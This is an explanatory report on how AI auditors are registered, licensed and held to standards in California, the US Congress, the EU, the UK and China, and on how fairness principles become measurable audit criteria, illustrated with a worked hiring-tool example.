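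CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text, which requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up the register by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Earlier versions set the date two years sooner. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit of whether the vendor's bias checks satisfy California's discrimination law would presumably count. An audit of the vendor's promise to explain its rejections might not, if no state law requires explanations. The register may therefore miss much of what distinguishes an ethics audit from a legal one.

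To register, auditors give the agency their contact details, any certifications, the state laws under which they audit and a description of their services in at most 500 words. They also file their standard operating procedure, which must name the standards they use and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They can redact trade secrets. The annual fee can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

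The law requires no exam or minimum experience, and the agency doesn't have to assess applicants' skills before giving them a number. Once an auditor is registered, the people assigned to an audit must collectively have the knowledge, skills and abilities it requires, including any specialised expertise. Registered auditors must also avoid conflicts of interest and keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years.

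Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This wording lets the duty change as standards change, without a new law each time. But the text sets no transition period between versions of a standard, and where no suitable standard exists, the auditor has little guidance beyond its own procedure. Auditors must, however, update their entry within 90 days of any change that makes it materially inaccurate or incomplete.

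Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give them written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It must keep misconduct reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, but it does not have to make them public.

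### The exemptions for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence, competence and the contents of reports if they follow the California Accountancy Act and the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their audit reports must still address the subjects the law lists.

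There is a decent case for letting accountants audit AI systems. They already have a professional code, a regulator and a licence they can lose, and most AI auditors don't have all three. The accountants' code also requires competence, so an accountant who knows nothing about software would break it by taking on a technical audit alone.

It is unclear who would notice if an accountant broke the law. If the agency determines that one has, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates and reports back. The board's expertise is in accounting, so it may struggle to judge whether a test of a hiring tool used enough applications. The procedure also seems odd, because the agency has to reach a conclusion before the board starts investigating.

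### California's verification organisations

SB 813 creates the more selective tier. Its enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that the agency has designated because of the auditor's demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria and decide how to apply them and how to suspend or end a designation. Possible grounds for suspending or ending a designation include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

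Under this law, an agency reviews auditors' competence beforehand. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether they employ or engage people with enough technical expertise. The criteria in the law don't include ethics or contact with the people an AI system affects, though the agency could add both.

The agency must review its criteria "regularly" and revise them to reflect changes in state law, technology, industry standards and best practice, but the law sets no interval. It also doesn't specify whether an organisation designated under the old criteria must reapply under the new ones, or how long it would have. Starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation, each IVO must file a yearly report that summarises its standards and methods and lists any changes to the information in its application.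 The agency could use these reports to spot an IVO that has fallen behind.

Under an explicit provision of the law, no developer or user of AI has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit. Although California checks the skills of IVOs, it doesn't check in advance the skills of the auditors it requires to register. The two laws would work together better if a future law on, say, hiring tools required an audit by a designated IVO.

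SB 813 changed substantially before becoming law, and descriptions of older versions still circulate. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the original plan, in which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, for renewable three-year terms. If a developer was sued over harm from a certified model, it would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff rebutted that presumption. The final law treats an audit against a standard identified under it only as relevant evidence. This removes a strong reason for developers to pay for an audit, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

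*SB 813* (2026), the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill in which a seven-member commission would set a minimum standard and an advanced one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The legislature dropped the commission and both standards. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This probably answers the Chamber's objection, but it guarantees the industry a role in choosing the criteria for its own auditors. Labour, consumer and civil-society groups have no guaranteed role, though the agency can consult them.

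### Federal licences

In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a stricter model in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to retain a federally licensed IVO. The director of a new federal centre could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it audits achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

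The draft defines an acceptable level of catastrophic risk as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh. It is strange to ask an auditor with purely technical skills to judge this, because how much medical progress would justify a small chance of a thousand deaths is a moral question on which engineers have no special authority. Finding that a model meets this standard is also very demanding if read literally, since an auditor can recommend a safeguard but can't ensure that a developer adopts it.

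A separate bill on frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has since overtaken the draft. The bill draws on the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would move licensing to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules. Applicants would have to describe the technical qualifications of their staff and any subcontractors.

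The bill would require a licensed IVO only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would have fewer duties, including a yearly compliance audit. Their auditors would need no licence, only "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The developer would judge, at least initially, whether an auditor has shown this competence.

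Both versions require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. This is the clearest provision on changing standards in any of these schemes, and it goes further than SB 813's instruction to keep the criteria up to date. Both also require revocation if models the IVO has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. The July bill adds an exception, absent from the June draft, for an IVO that reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections but was ignored by the developer, provided the IVO was not itself at fault. Without that exception, an IVO could have lost its licence because of the developer's negligence, and auditors might have avoided the riskiest models.

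Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, praises the bill for licensing competing IVOs rather than fixing one method of testing in law. It argues that IVOs can improve their methods, and that the government can revoke an IVO's licence when its work fails in practice. Competition suits a field whose methods go out of date quickly. But IVOs can also compete by being lenient, and waiting for failures in practice is a poor way to detect leniency when a failure could be a catastrophe. Regular re-checks of their work, like those in Gujarat, would give earlier warning. The bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) includes a weaker safeguard of the same sort. It requires the Comptroller General, who heads the congressional audit office GAO, to report each year on the IVO market and its independence.

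None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill going to two House committees on 23 July and records no later step. In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

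If it did pass, it would also stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for auditing catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the Illinois law requiring yearly audits as a target. California's register might well survive, because it places duties on auditors and also covers systems such as hiring tools.

### Virginia and the United Kingdom

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation, but does not itself license any. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, correctly lists Virginia among the states with new laws on auditing in its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and expects a licensing bill to come before legislators in early 2027.

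The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, compares certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting the firms they work for, and favours starting with the professionals. Accreditation is hard to introduce early because the accreditation body needs settled standards to inspect firms against, and AI auditing has few. The government planned to bring together professional bodies and other organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and it promised £11 million for new assurance methods. The roadmap does not create a register of auditors or require anyone to use an approved one.

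One clear advantage of starting with people is that a skills framework can include ethics and knowledge of the field, which neither the California criteria nor the federal bill spells out. But a voluntary code does little to constrain a firm that never signs it.

### Whether the profession has to exist first

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 in a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis. They called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards, no firm rules of conduct for auditors and too few resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct. If they are right, a law requiring audits would send companies to auditors who aren't ready for the work.

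The committee instead concluded from the same letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to hold auditors accountable, which the bills were meant to create. Within limits, this is a fair reply, because trade groups can't reasonably cite the absence of rules as a reason never to write any.

"Virtually non-existent" is also an exaggeration, at least outside frontier AI. A British government report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists, though that count isn't evidence that they were competent. The letter is more accurate about frontier models. The outside investigation at OpenAI in July depended on just three people.

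Supporters of a legal duty reply that firms train auditors when they expect customers, so waiting for the profession to appear first means waiting indefinitely. The history of accounting partly supports them. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, ten years before the first society of accountants received a royal charter. But the law didn't require company auditors to have a professional qualification until about a century later. In Gujarat, too, a court order created a market of certified audit firms, but it didn't make their reports honest.

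A duty therefore seems to create auditors much more reliably than it makes them competent or honest. It makes sense to announce the duty early, so that there is time to write criteria and train people before it takes effect. California's dates allow for this, although the state has yet to attach a general duty to them. Funding would also help. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, has proposed that governments explore licensing for independent evaluators and fund new organisations that want to become evaluators. The company would benefit from having more auditors to choose from, but so would everyone else.

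### Weak auditors with official numbers

Registers can make weak auditors look official, and AB 1405 is vulnerable to this. In 2029, a two-person consultancy that can't test software could write a procedure that cites ISO and NIST, pay the fee and receive a registration number. The law would then require it to display that number clearly on all its advertising. The state must publish a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement, but the statement appears on the agency's website, where a small employer who sees the advertisement may never read it.

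The consultancy would break the law by accepting an audit beyond its abilities. But the law has it deliver its report to the auditee, which may welcome an undemanding audit and has no reason to complain. The consultancy's own employees could report it, and the law protects them if they do. The law expressly allows the agency to investigate after an employee's report, but doesn't mention spot checks. The agency can adopt further standards of competence, and it would be wise to do so before 2029, perhaps by requiring evidence of past work. It could also ask auditors to print the disclaimer next to the number.

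### Universities and campaign groups

Stricter approval, on the other hand, can exclude people who do good work outside the commercial market. AB 1405 seems fairly harmless to most of them. Journalists who compare risk scores with court records, or researchers who send a chatbot thousands of questions, are not assessing a company's internal controls, so their work probably falls outside the definition of a covered audit. A university team that examined a vendor's code and bias checks from the inside, as Wilson's did at Pymetrics, might well need to register if state law required those checks. A university could manage the paperwork, but a small campaign group would find it harder to keep records for ten years, and neither gets exemptions like those for accountants. SB 813, at least, expressly includes academic institutions and non-profits among the auditors that could become IVOs.

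University departments would find it harder to qualify under the federal bill. A department that takes research grants from AI companies might fail the test of independence from the industry, and few departments could assess all of biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The bill partly addresses this lack of breadth by letting a licensed auditor (IVO) subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. A biology laboratory could then contribute its expertise without getting a licence.

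A company may also dismiss an uninvited auditor's findings because the auditor has no licence. ProPublica had none when it examined COMPAS. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by stating that auditors need a licence to carry out a required audit, but not to test a system and publish the results.

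## National and international AI ethics standards and how they have changed

An approved auditor still needs a standard to audit against. The best-known AI standards range from declarations between governments, which do not legally bind companies, to laws with fines. The table orders them by how binding they are.

| Standard | Force | What it asks | Outside review | Latest dated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
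| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Declaration | National policies that protect rights, dignity and the environment | Not required | Adopted November 2021 |
| OECD AI Principles | Declaration | Fair, transparent, safe and accountable AI | Not required | Revised May 2024 |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Treaty | AI use that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Independent national oversight, but no audit of each system | Opened for signature September 2024 |
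| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | A process for finding, measuring and managing risks | Optional | Published January 2023, with a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | A system for managing AI within an organisation | Only for a certificate | Published December 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Law | Bans on some uses and requirements for high-risk ones | For some biometric systems and some products | Amended July 2026 |
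| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Law | Transparency, and risk management for high-impact systems | Encouraged | In force January 2026 |
| China's AI ethics review measures | Government rules | Ethics review of AI research and development | For listed high-risk activities | Published April 2026 |

### Declarations, a treaty and voluntary frameworks

UNESCO's Recommendation, which 193 countries adopted in 2021, is the broadest of these texts. It rules out the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and UNESCO has added an Ethical Impact Assessment for checking individual systems. Governments report on their progress, but the Recommendation does not require companies to give auditors access. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

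The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. It revised them in 2024, partly in response to generative AI, giving more weight to misinformation and the environment and calling for ways to override or safely shut down a system that causes harm. This wording is too general for an auditor to do much with. But the EU used the OECD's definition of an AI system, updated in November 2023, almost unchanged in its AI Act, so a declaration can still determine which systems a law covers.

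The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the treaty. It binds only the countries that ratify it. They must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights. For other companies, each country can apply the treaty's duties or deal with the risks in its own way. Each country must also have independent oversight, but an existing data protection authority could provide it without ever testing a particular hiring tool.

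NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy, explainability and fairness. It suggests that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system, so a company can follow it without hiring an outside assessor. ISO/IEC 42001 is also generally recognised, although the Transparency Coalition calls NIST's framework the only such framework for managing AI risk. The coalition also reports that NIST is updating its framework, but the page the coalition links to describes a supplement for critical infrastructure. A larger change may follow, because the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

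ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects people and to audit its own management of AI at planned intervals. The organisation needs an outside audit only if it wants a certificate. The engineering association IEEE offers a separate certification for the ethics of AI systems.

South Korea's AI law is binding but requires little outside review. Operators of high-impact systems, which include hiring tools, must manage risks and provide human supervision. They should "endeavour" to obtain verification or certification beforehand, so a vendor that tries but fails to obtain it has arguably complied. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

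### When the EU requires an outside body

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its duties start later. A system can be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

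Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets set requirements. Who carries it out depends on the system.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
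| Any other biometric system in Annex III | An outside body |
| Product whose own law requires an outside body | That outside body, which also checks the AI requirements |
| Product whose own law allows a self-check based on standards | The manufacturer, if it has fully applied the standards for both the product and the AI |

A provider that assesses its own system reviews its quality management, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and signs a declaration. No outsider has to review this work before the system is sold, although authorities can demand the documentation later. The hiring tool therefore needs no independent audit under the EU AI Act, whereas New York City requires one every year.

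The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. It confirms that biometric systems are currently the only systems in Annex III that can require assessment by an outside body. They include systems that pick faces out of a crowd, sort people by traits such as age, or infer emotions. The assessor is normally a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose. It examines the provider's quality management and documentation, and can ask for further tests. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority carries out the assessment instead.

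Whether a product needs outside assessment depends mostly on the law for that type of product. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease usually already needs assessment by a notified body. EU toy law lets a manufacturer assess a toy itself if harmonised standards cover all the safety requirements and it has followed them. The Omnibus clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. But to keep assessing the product itself, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for AI. A product that falls under both annexes follows the procedure in its product law.

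Providers also make the first judgement on whether an Annex III system is high-risk. They can exempt one that poses no significant risk if they document their reasoning and register the system. The hiring tool couldn't use this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

Notified bodies need time to prepare. Those that already check products may assess the AI in them for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also adds codes for the kinds of AI a body is competent to assess, and classes AI agents as an "emerging" technology. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment required for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises.

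The EU AI Act has different rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to use a notified body. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice are also expected to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

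A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Companies don't have to follow it, but if they do, authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A provider that doesn't follow the standard can still comply with the law, but has to make its own case that, for example, its training data were representative enough.

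The AI standards come from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee drafts a text, the national members comment on it in an "enquiry", and a formal vote normally follows. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal contains a reference to it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, has the reference published.

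Because the AI standards were running late, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the vote on delayed drafts that had a positive enquiry. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but comments from the enquiry have to go into the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

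EN 18286 is the first standard supporting the Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a fundamental step towards compliance. It sets out how providers of AI systems in any sector should manage quality. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring the same presumption of conformity, although the two standards cover similar topics.

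EN 18286 covers only the Act's article on quality management. A hiring vendor that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for how it organises its work, but not those on bias in its scores. The standard also doesn't let a biometric provider avoid assessment by an outside body, because that requires standards for the Act's technical requirements. One of these is cybersecurity, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the cybersecurity standard as an unpublished draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. Slightly perversely, the more standards the committee finishes before the biometric rules apply, the fewer biometric providers will need an outside assessor.

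The drafters, who work for standards bodies that voters can't remove, also make ethical choices when they decide how a provider should test for bias or how much human oversight is enough. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in this process. The European Ombudsman's case record (2026) shows that a decision on 25 November found no maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman still asked the Commission for more openness about how these organisations develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The rules for making standards may also change. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace the regulation on which the whole system is based.

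### What the Digital Omnibus did to the dates

The requirements for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first deadline. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. Its stated reasons are that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

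The delay has lasting effects because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. If the hiring vendor made its first European sale in November 2027, it could keep selling that design for years without meeting the requirements. Most AI vendors update their products too often to benefit for long, but the exemption gives them a reason to put off major redesigns, including those that would make a tool fairer.

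Older AI systems intended for public authorities must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act takes full effect in 2028, which is correct for new systems but not for these older ones.

The Omnibus also tightened the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards.

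Another amendment now lets companies that provide or use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, even if the system isn't high-risk. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would bar outside auditors from seeing the data, so they would have to design the bias test and rely on the company's staff to run it.

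### China's ethics review

China has gone furthest in making ethics review compulsory, although most of it takes place inside the organisation under review. The 2023 *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the general rules. Any organisation doing ethically sensitive research must set up a review committee. Research that needs review ranges from editing human germ cells to developing AI models that can manipulate public opinion.

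Rules specifically for AI followed in 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that ten government departments adopted them on 20 March, and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* dates their publication to 2 April. They are final, though the word "trial" in the title suggests that the government expects to revise them. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* is an English translation of the 2025 draft, which readers could easily mistake for the final rules. CSET notes there that it is still translating the final version.

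Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* explains that companies, universities and hospitals are responsible for reviewing their own AI work and should set up ethics committees to do so. Local authorities and government departments may also establish service centres that carry out reviews on commission. Both committees and centres assess whether a project has scientific and social value, whether its goals serve human well-being and whether its risks are reasonable, according to an English version of the measures from GMT8 Press. Reviews can follow a general, simplified or emergency procedure.

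High-risk projects also go through expert re-examination. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) says these include human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* adds highly autonomous decision-making and AI that can mobilise public opinion, and says the re-examination is mandatory and done by third-party experts. Companies also have to submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm with the authorities, so skipping the review could hold up a product.

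A service centre is not allowed to both review and re-examine the same project, so it cannot check its own work. But the centres also offer training and consulting, the same combination of services that raises doubts about accounting firms. They are also not independent of the state. While this matters little for a medical device, it matters a great deal for a system that influences public opinion, because the government has its own interest in the result.

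China's list of high-risk activities differs from the EU's. A hiring tool is high-risk in the EU but probably isn't in China, unless it has some unusual feature. China requires outside experts to review a news app that can sway public opinion, while the AI Act doesn't list news recommendation as a high-risk use. Even when the EU treats a system as high-risk, as with the hiring tool, it often lets the provider assess its own system.

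### Five kinds of change

When EN 18286 became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, auditors could for the first time check a provider's quality management against a text with legal effect under the AI Act.

After the OECD revised its principles on 3 May 2024, an auditor who had promised to assess a system "against the OECD principles" had to consider whether anyone could safely shut the system down if it caused harm. Auditors also need a plan for clients who are still moving from the old version to the new one.

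On 24 July 2026, the Omnibus delayed the duty to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but left the requirements themselves in place. An auditor can still test the hiring tool against the Act's rules on data quality, and a failure would be worth knowing about, but it wouldn't be a breach until December 2027 at the earliest.

Governments sometimes withdraw a standard altogether. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Some apparent withdrawals only move requirements to another law. Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

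Officials can change what a rule requires without amending its text, by issuing a new interpretation. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines under which "workplace" also covers job candidates during recruitment. Before then, a vendor that scored applicants' emotions from their faces might have argued that an applicant isn't yet at work. Such guidelines don't bind the courts, but an auditor who ignored them would advise the vendor poorly.

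Guidance on how to interpret the rules can also arrive late. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026, but Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed the deadline. In June, Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) still relied on a draft of the guidelines.

### US law turns from discrimination to catastrophe

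The first American laws to require audits of AI were about discrimination. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer there can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, advised employers that they could be liable for a biased tool even if a vendor had designed it. Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

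Federal policy reversed in 2025. The agency took its AI guidance off its website in January. In April, Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Most bias audits of hiring tools measure disparate impact.

Meanwhile, states began regulating the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these, roughly, as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which, according to the Transparency Coalition, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year and undergo an annual audit by an independent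 third party. The coalition links the urgency of this work to the attack on Hugging Face, but notes that state lawmakers had begun it before the attack.

The change in focus leaves out much of what people usually mean by AI ethics. Under California's definition, wrongly rejecting a million job applicants because of their race wouldn't count as a catastrophe, since nobody dies and no property is damaged. The coalition writes that state lawmakers use NIST's framework as a baseline. But the catastrophic-risk laws deal mainly with safety, security and some transparency, out of NIST's seven characteristics. They leave out fairness, privacy and an applicant's chance to get an explanation.

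Lawmakers had reasons to aim the new audit duties at catastrophic risks. A catastrophe can't be undone, existing law did little to prevent one, and a narrow law is easier to pass. Discrimination by an AI tool is also already illegal. Federal civil rights law applies to employers whatever software they use, and since January 2026 Illinois has expressly prohibited them from using AI in ways that discriminate. But enforcement of these laws relies mostly on complaints, and rejected applicants seldom know how a tool scored anyone else. An outside audit could find a pattern of discrimination, but the new duties don't cover it.

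### One chatbot under two standards

An auditor can cover the gaps between American laws by adding criteria, since one audit can check for both catastrophic risk and discrimination. Other standards contradict each other. Suppose a company offers a chatbot in China and abroad, and the chatbot refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, AI that generates or filters content should respect freedom of expression and access to information, so an auditor applying it would have to record a failure.

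If the company then made the chatbot answer accurately, it would conflict with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values". The newer ethics review would not help, since its purpose, as CSET summarises it, is to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". So no single version of the chatbot can pass under both standards, even though China adopted UNESCO's text. The company could run a version in China that doesn't answer the question and a version elsewhere that does. Two honest auditors might then approve opposite behaviour in what customers think of as the same product.

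## Turning ethical principles into criteria an auditor can check

The OECD, UNESCO and NIST all include fairness in their principles, but none specifies how much a hiring tool's results for men and women may differ before it counts as unfair. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, count this vagueness among the main obstacles to auditing AI. They add that principles can conflict, for instance when openness about how a tool works threatens its security or the vendor's trade secrets. Somebody therefore has to decide what a principle requires in a particular case before an auditor can check whether a tool complies.

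### From principle to threshold

For the hiring tool, the principle might be that it treats applicants fairly. One possible criterion is that the tool selects men and women at similar rates. The measure is the number used to check this, such as the women's selection rate divided by the men's. The threshold is the lowest acceptable value, such as 0.80. Once these are fixed, the auditor can reach a finding mostly by arithmetic.

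Each step loses part of the ethical principle. The criterion on selection rates leaves out explanations and career breaks, which an applicant might also consider part of fairness. To calculate the measure, the auditor must decide whether "selected" means reaching the top 100 or getting the job. The threshold sets how much inequality the auditor will tolerate.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that hiding applicants' sex from the tool doesn't work, because other details reveal it. A CV that mentions a women's football club reveals the applicant's sex almost as clearly as a first name does. A tool can therefore pass a test that changes only the names and still mark women down.

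### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tries the tool on 300 applications, and independent recruiters have already judged which applicants are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified | 100 | 35 |
| Selected (all of them qualified) | 60 | 21 |
| Share of all applicants selected | 30% | 21% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 60% | 60% |

The impact ratio compares the selection rates:

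Impact ratio = (women selected ÷ all women) ÷ (men selected ÷ all men) = 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

This is below 0.80, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only the qualified applicants:

Pr(selected | qualified woman) = Pr(selected | qualified man)

"Pr" means probability, and the bar means "given that the applicant is a". The tool selected 21 of 35 qualified women and 60 of 100 qualified men, 60 percent of each group, so it passes.

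The results differ because half the men are qualified but only 35 percent of the women are. A tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women, so its impact ratio would also be 0.70. Hardt and colleagues object to requiring equal selection rates partly because the requirement would rule out such a tool. They also object that a company could equalise the rates by choosing carefully among the men and picking women at random.

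The four-fifths rule is less rigid than a pass mark. It comes from guidelines that four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. According to the official text, EEOC (2024), agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but may make an exception if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The example might qualify, because a tool that favoured neither sex would still produce a gap at least this wide in about one trial in ten. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. An employer can also justify a low ratio by showing that the selection method is a valid test for the job. An auditor who passes every tool above 0.80 and fails the rest is therefore applying a cruder rule than the guidelines.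 New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish the impact ratios that an auditor calculates, but sets no pass mark.

### Why the choice of criterion is an ethical decision

If the supermarket has only 81 interviews to offer and wants a ratio of at least 0.80, it has to interview 24 women and 57 men. Three qualified women gain a place and three qualified men lose one. The tool would then select 69 percent of qualified women and 57 percent of qualified men, which breaks equal opportunity. More data about the tool wouldn't settle the disagreement between people who will object because they think equally qualified applicants deserve equal chances and those who may approve because they think women had an unfair disadvantage in getting qualified.

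Equal opportunity also depends on what "qualified" means. Suppose the supermarket requires a forklift licence, and local employers have mostly paid for men to get one. The tool can satisfy equal opportunity and still pass on this earlier unfairness. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that equality of opportunity can't address "stunted ambition". A woman who grew up believing that warehouse work was for men may never have trained for it, so she wouldn't be among the qualified applicants.

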